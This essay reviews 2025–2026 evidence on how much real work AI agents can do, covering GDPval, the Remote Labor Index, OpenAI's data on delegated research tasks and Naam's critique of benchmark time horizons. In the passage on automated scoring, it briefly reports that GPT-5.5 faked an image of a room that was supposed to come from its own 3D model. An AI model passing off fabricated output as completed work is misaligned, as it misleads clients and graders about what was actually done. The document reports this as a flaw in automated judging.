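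Part of the difference probably comes from tools. GDPval rewards handling files and producing well-designed documents, abilities that improved quickly in this period, while the MIT study asked for a short written answer. The scoring also matters, because when two pieces of work are close in quality, a small improvement can turn many narrow losses into ties or wins, even if a manager would have accepted either version. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to improve its models on its own benchmark, although a competitor's model came first when GDPval launched.

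Neither study shows which tasks companies will pay AI to do. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake, because the economic effects of the best models will be concentrated in a few fields, such as chip design and finance. They promote a rival benchmark covering 11 such fields. Their benchmark is useful for tracking where the most expensive models are worth their price, but it can't show how wide a range of workplace tasks AI can do.

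A forecast of GDPval scores for the end of 2026 might be impossible to resolve. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead featured other tests of computer use and professional work, including AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam.

The testing company Artificial Analysis still runs GDPval's tasks, but it gives models Elo ratings by comparing them with one another. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with 1866 points, 10 ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well within the margin of error. These ratings can keep rising after models have overtaken the professionals, so the benchmark won't saturate in the same way. But they are relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600, so they can't extend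 the earlier series of comparisons with human work.

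## Paid freelance projects and delegated research work

GDPval and the MIT study both use tasks that researchers have separated from a job and described in full. Two other measures are closer to how people assign work in practice. The Remote Labor Index counts how many paid freelance projects an AI agent can finish to a client's standard. OpenAI tracks how often its researchers give an agent a task and the agent completes it without help. Scores on both rose quickly in 2026, but critics of time-horizon forecasts cite OpenAI's figures as evidence that those forecasts are exaggerated.

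### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs and web games. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work.

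Three people independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. A nearly finished animation and a corrupted file both count as failures.

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six had cost clients $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

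The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their reliability. If two judges each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At an acceptance rate of 41%, random judges would agree only about 52% of the time, so high agreement on recent models' work would be much better evidence. Judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each piece of work, which makes hidden flaws easy to miss.

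The index excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months

The table shows how the record rose. Its February date is the release date of Claude Opus 4.6, and its project counts are calculated from the percentages.

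| Date | Best agent | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The scores up to June come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports 2.9% for Manus 1.6 Max, 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* dates Fable 5's result to eight months after the launch. The November score comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

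A forecaster could have extended the early scores in a straight line, in either percentages or log-odds. The forecast would have depended heavily on which scores were available.

| Scores used | Method | Forecast for June 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and February | Percentages | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| October and February | Log-odds | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| October and June | Percentages | None | 24% |
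| October and June | Log-odds | None | 40% |
| Outcome | | 15.8% | 41.3% |

With only the first two scores, both methods' forecasts were far too low. Those scores differ by four projects, which could easily be chance, so they barely determine a slope. By June the log-odds line's forecast was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck, since the same method gives 54% for November when it uses only the February and June scores.

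Between February and June, the Center also changed how it ran the agents. It gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Some of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% may therefore come from the new setup. The setup explains less of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, since both used it. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

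Automated scoring would have produced a different trend. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human scores of four earlier models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human judges scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room that should have come from its 3D model. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file, and using such software is among the things AI agents do worst. The automated judge still ranked the models well, so forecasters could use it to tell which model is better, but not to estimate how many projects each can finish.

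### Why the score rose so suddenly

Most failed work fell into four groups: files that didn't open, missing parts, poor quality and parts that didn't match one another. If a project has to pass an independent check for each problem, its chance of success is the four pass rates multiplied together, as with the steps in finding a software flaw. An agent that passes each check 40% of the time will complete 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the projects. At 63% per check it will complete 16%, and at 80%, 41%. These pass rates are invented, but they show that fairly steady improvement on each check could produce the index's sudden rise.

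One of the Center's examples shows progress that the score did not reflect. A client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models' designs, but a client would have rejected it because the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional.

Mazeika and colleagues had included a second measure that gives credit for such progress. Judges compare two agents' work on the same project and choose the one that is closer to acceptable. Their choices are used to calculate Elo ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. At launch the agents ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally rated higher. An agent rated d points below the professionals should match or beat them with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which is 5% for a gap of 500 points, 15% for 300 and 36% for 100. Narrowing the gap from 500 points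 to 300 therefore adds 10 percentage points, and narrowing it from 300 to 100 adds 21.

The log-odds of success on the index rose by about 3.3 in 13 months, or roughly 3 a year. On single tasks, where Mertens and colleagues found smooth progress, the yearly gain was only 0.411. The comparison exaggerates the difference in the models' own progress, because the agents' tools and budgets on the index changed along with the best models. Forecasters still have a reason not to infer smooth progress on projects from smooth progress on tasks.

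### What traders expected

The AI Digest survey for 2026 asked respondents to forecast the best score on the Remote Labor Index by the end of the year, and Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* copied the question. In February 2026, the traders' median forecast was a score of about 30%. They gave a 6% chance to a score below 10%, and about a one-in-three chance to a score of 40% or more.

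The question hasn't resolved, but a score of 41.3% would fall near the 69th percentile of that forecast. The forecast can be split into eight yes-or-no questions about whether the score will reach 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%. If the final score is between 40% and 50%, the traders' mean Brier score on these will be about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance. Their median was too low, but even when the record was still below 5%, they had allowed for a large jump.

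The rules could lead to a different result. The market counts only scores in official releases from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety, so a figure in a developer's announcement isn't enough. It also applies the survey's limit on computing costs, so a high score could fail to count because it cost too much. If project costs follow a log-normal distribution with the published median and mean, the limit would average about $40 a project for a score of 15.8% and $110 for a score of 41.3%. Fable 5's cap of $150 was higher than either, though its actual spending may have been lower.

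### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

Freelance projects come from outside the AI industry. OpenAI has published data on work that matters more directly for forecasts of AI speeding up AI research. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI reported how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

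| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In METR's tests, agents were also weak at work that needs judgement.

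For OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Task lengths were also estimated rather than measured. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not be comparable.

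Counting only unassisted successes understates how useful the agents are, because a researcher who answers one question from an agent may still save most of a day. According to the September report, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that share applied to March, when the unassisted success rate was 13%, agents and researchers together would have completed more than 26% of these tasks.

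### How delegation changes the trend

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. If so, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the delegated work and coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 30% to 47%.

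There is some evidence for such a shift. The September report says that agents' work on monitoring and technical help grew notably between January and August, but also that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the published trend would understate the agents' improvement. The reported figures can't show which effect was larger.

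OpenAI could separate them by giving each new model the same sample of past tasks, or by calculating success rates as if the mix of work had stayed the same as in March. The first method would be better, because tasks of the same type and length can still differ in difficulty. Neither would separate them completely, because a researcher who knows an agent's weaknesses writes better instructions.

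Other figures in the reports measure activity more than success. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62% more than in September. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The increase in cost partly reflects a move to more expensive models, and an agent that runs all night on a task and fails still adds to both figures.

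OpenAI also made a forecast about its own progress in autumn 2025, when it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced in its September report that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The unassisted success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35% in October, so whether the claim holds depends on how often such a system has to succeed and how much direction it may receive. The definition specifies neither, and OpenAI judged its own forecast. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be just as hard to score unless someone sets a pass mark beforehand.

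### Naam's critique of benchmark horizons

Naam compares OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google, with time horizons based on benchmarks. For the newest models, which METR can't measure reliably, he uses METR time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's.

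For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He suspects that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

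OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute figure. An S-shaped curve through 46% at about 2.8 hours and 35% at about 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the bands) gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure, but estimating it requires extending the curve well below the shortest task in either band.

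Because the curve is so flat, a 33-fold gap reflects a smaller difference in success rates than it might suggest. At a task length where the benchmark horizon implies 80% success, agents would succeed at about 28% of delegated tasks.

### Three objections

Naam's article also discusses three replies from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index might not be the best measure. At Epoch AI's rate of 5 points per doubling, the index would have to be wrong by about 25 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, to explain a 33-fold gap. The conversion could be wrong for long horizons, but the gap doesn't depend entirely on it. The Forecasting Research Institute put the longest 80% horizon on METR's tasks at 1.5 hours in April 2026, more than seven times OpenAI's internal figure from months later.

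Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain the ratio of 133, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal results, but not the ratio of 33, which compares two results from the same model. The factor of four between the two ratios is therefore a fair estimate of how much the choice of model matters.

Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, though he wants it to. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude. This measure can't be converted into a time horizon, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents are more reliable than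 OpenAI's.

The most important objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to implement an idea that can't work. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, and people have completed many of the rest, so impossible tasks are rarer in its tests. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability.

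The next table shows the same two-band calculation for March and October. The last row gives the horizon for the possible tasks, assuming that a fifth of all tasks were impossible in both months. OpenAI's published figures don't include the actual share of impossible tasks.

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
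| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% success on possible tasks | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

If the assumption is right, impossible tasks account for a factor of almost three in the October gap. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the October horizon would be 77 minutes, almost five times the original estimate.

The table also weakens Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecast. He bases it on the 80% horizon from June to October, which also grew slowly in this calculation. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon, as METR had warned can happen with its own estimates. These doubling times are imprecise because there are only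 two time bands and the mix of tasks changed. They still show that whether progress looks fast or slow can depend on the choice of threshold or on a modest share of impossible tasks.

### How much of the gap is forecasting error

Most of the 33-fold gap comes from differences in the tasks and the rules, not from forecasting error in the usual sense, because both horizons describe the same model at about the same time. Impossible tasks might explain a factor of three to five, which would leave a factor of roughly 7 to 11. The conversion from the Epoch index probably explains some of that. The rest would come from real differences, such as missing context, unclear goals and counting any human help as a failure.

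By Naam's figures, forecasts of the benchmark horizon itself don't look too high. He puts the horizon in *AI 2027* at about 22 hours, which is 111 times OpenAI's internal one and below the 26.7 hours he gives for the best model in September. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5. If the converted horizons are even roughly right, both groups' forecasts were far too low.

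Naam identifies the mistake of using a benchmark horizon to predict how much real work AI can do alone. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Someone who assumed that a benchmark horizon of one day meant agents could reliably do a day of delegated research would therefore expect that ability about 20 months too early, or earlier still if the gap keeps growing. Kokotajlo's guess that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of a year allows for part of this gap, and OpenAI's data are among the few measurements that could improve the guess.

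No correction factor would work for the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety looked for a time horizon there and found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding work that takes a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. Even a forecaster who knew METR's horizon exactly would have needed other evidence to predict the Remote Labor Index score.
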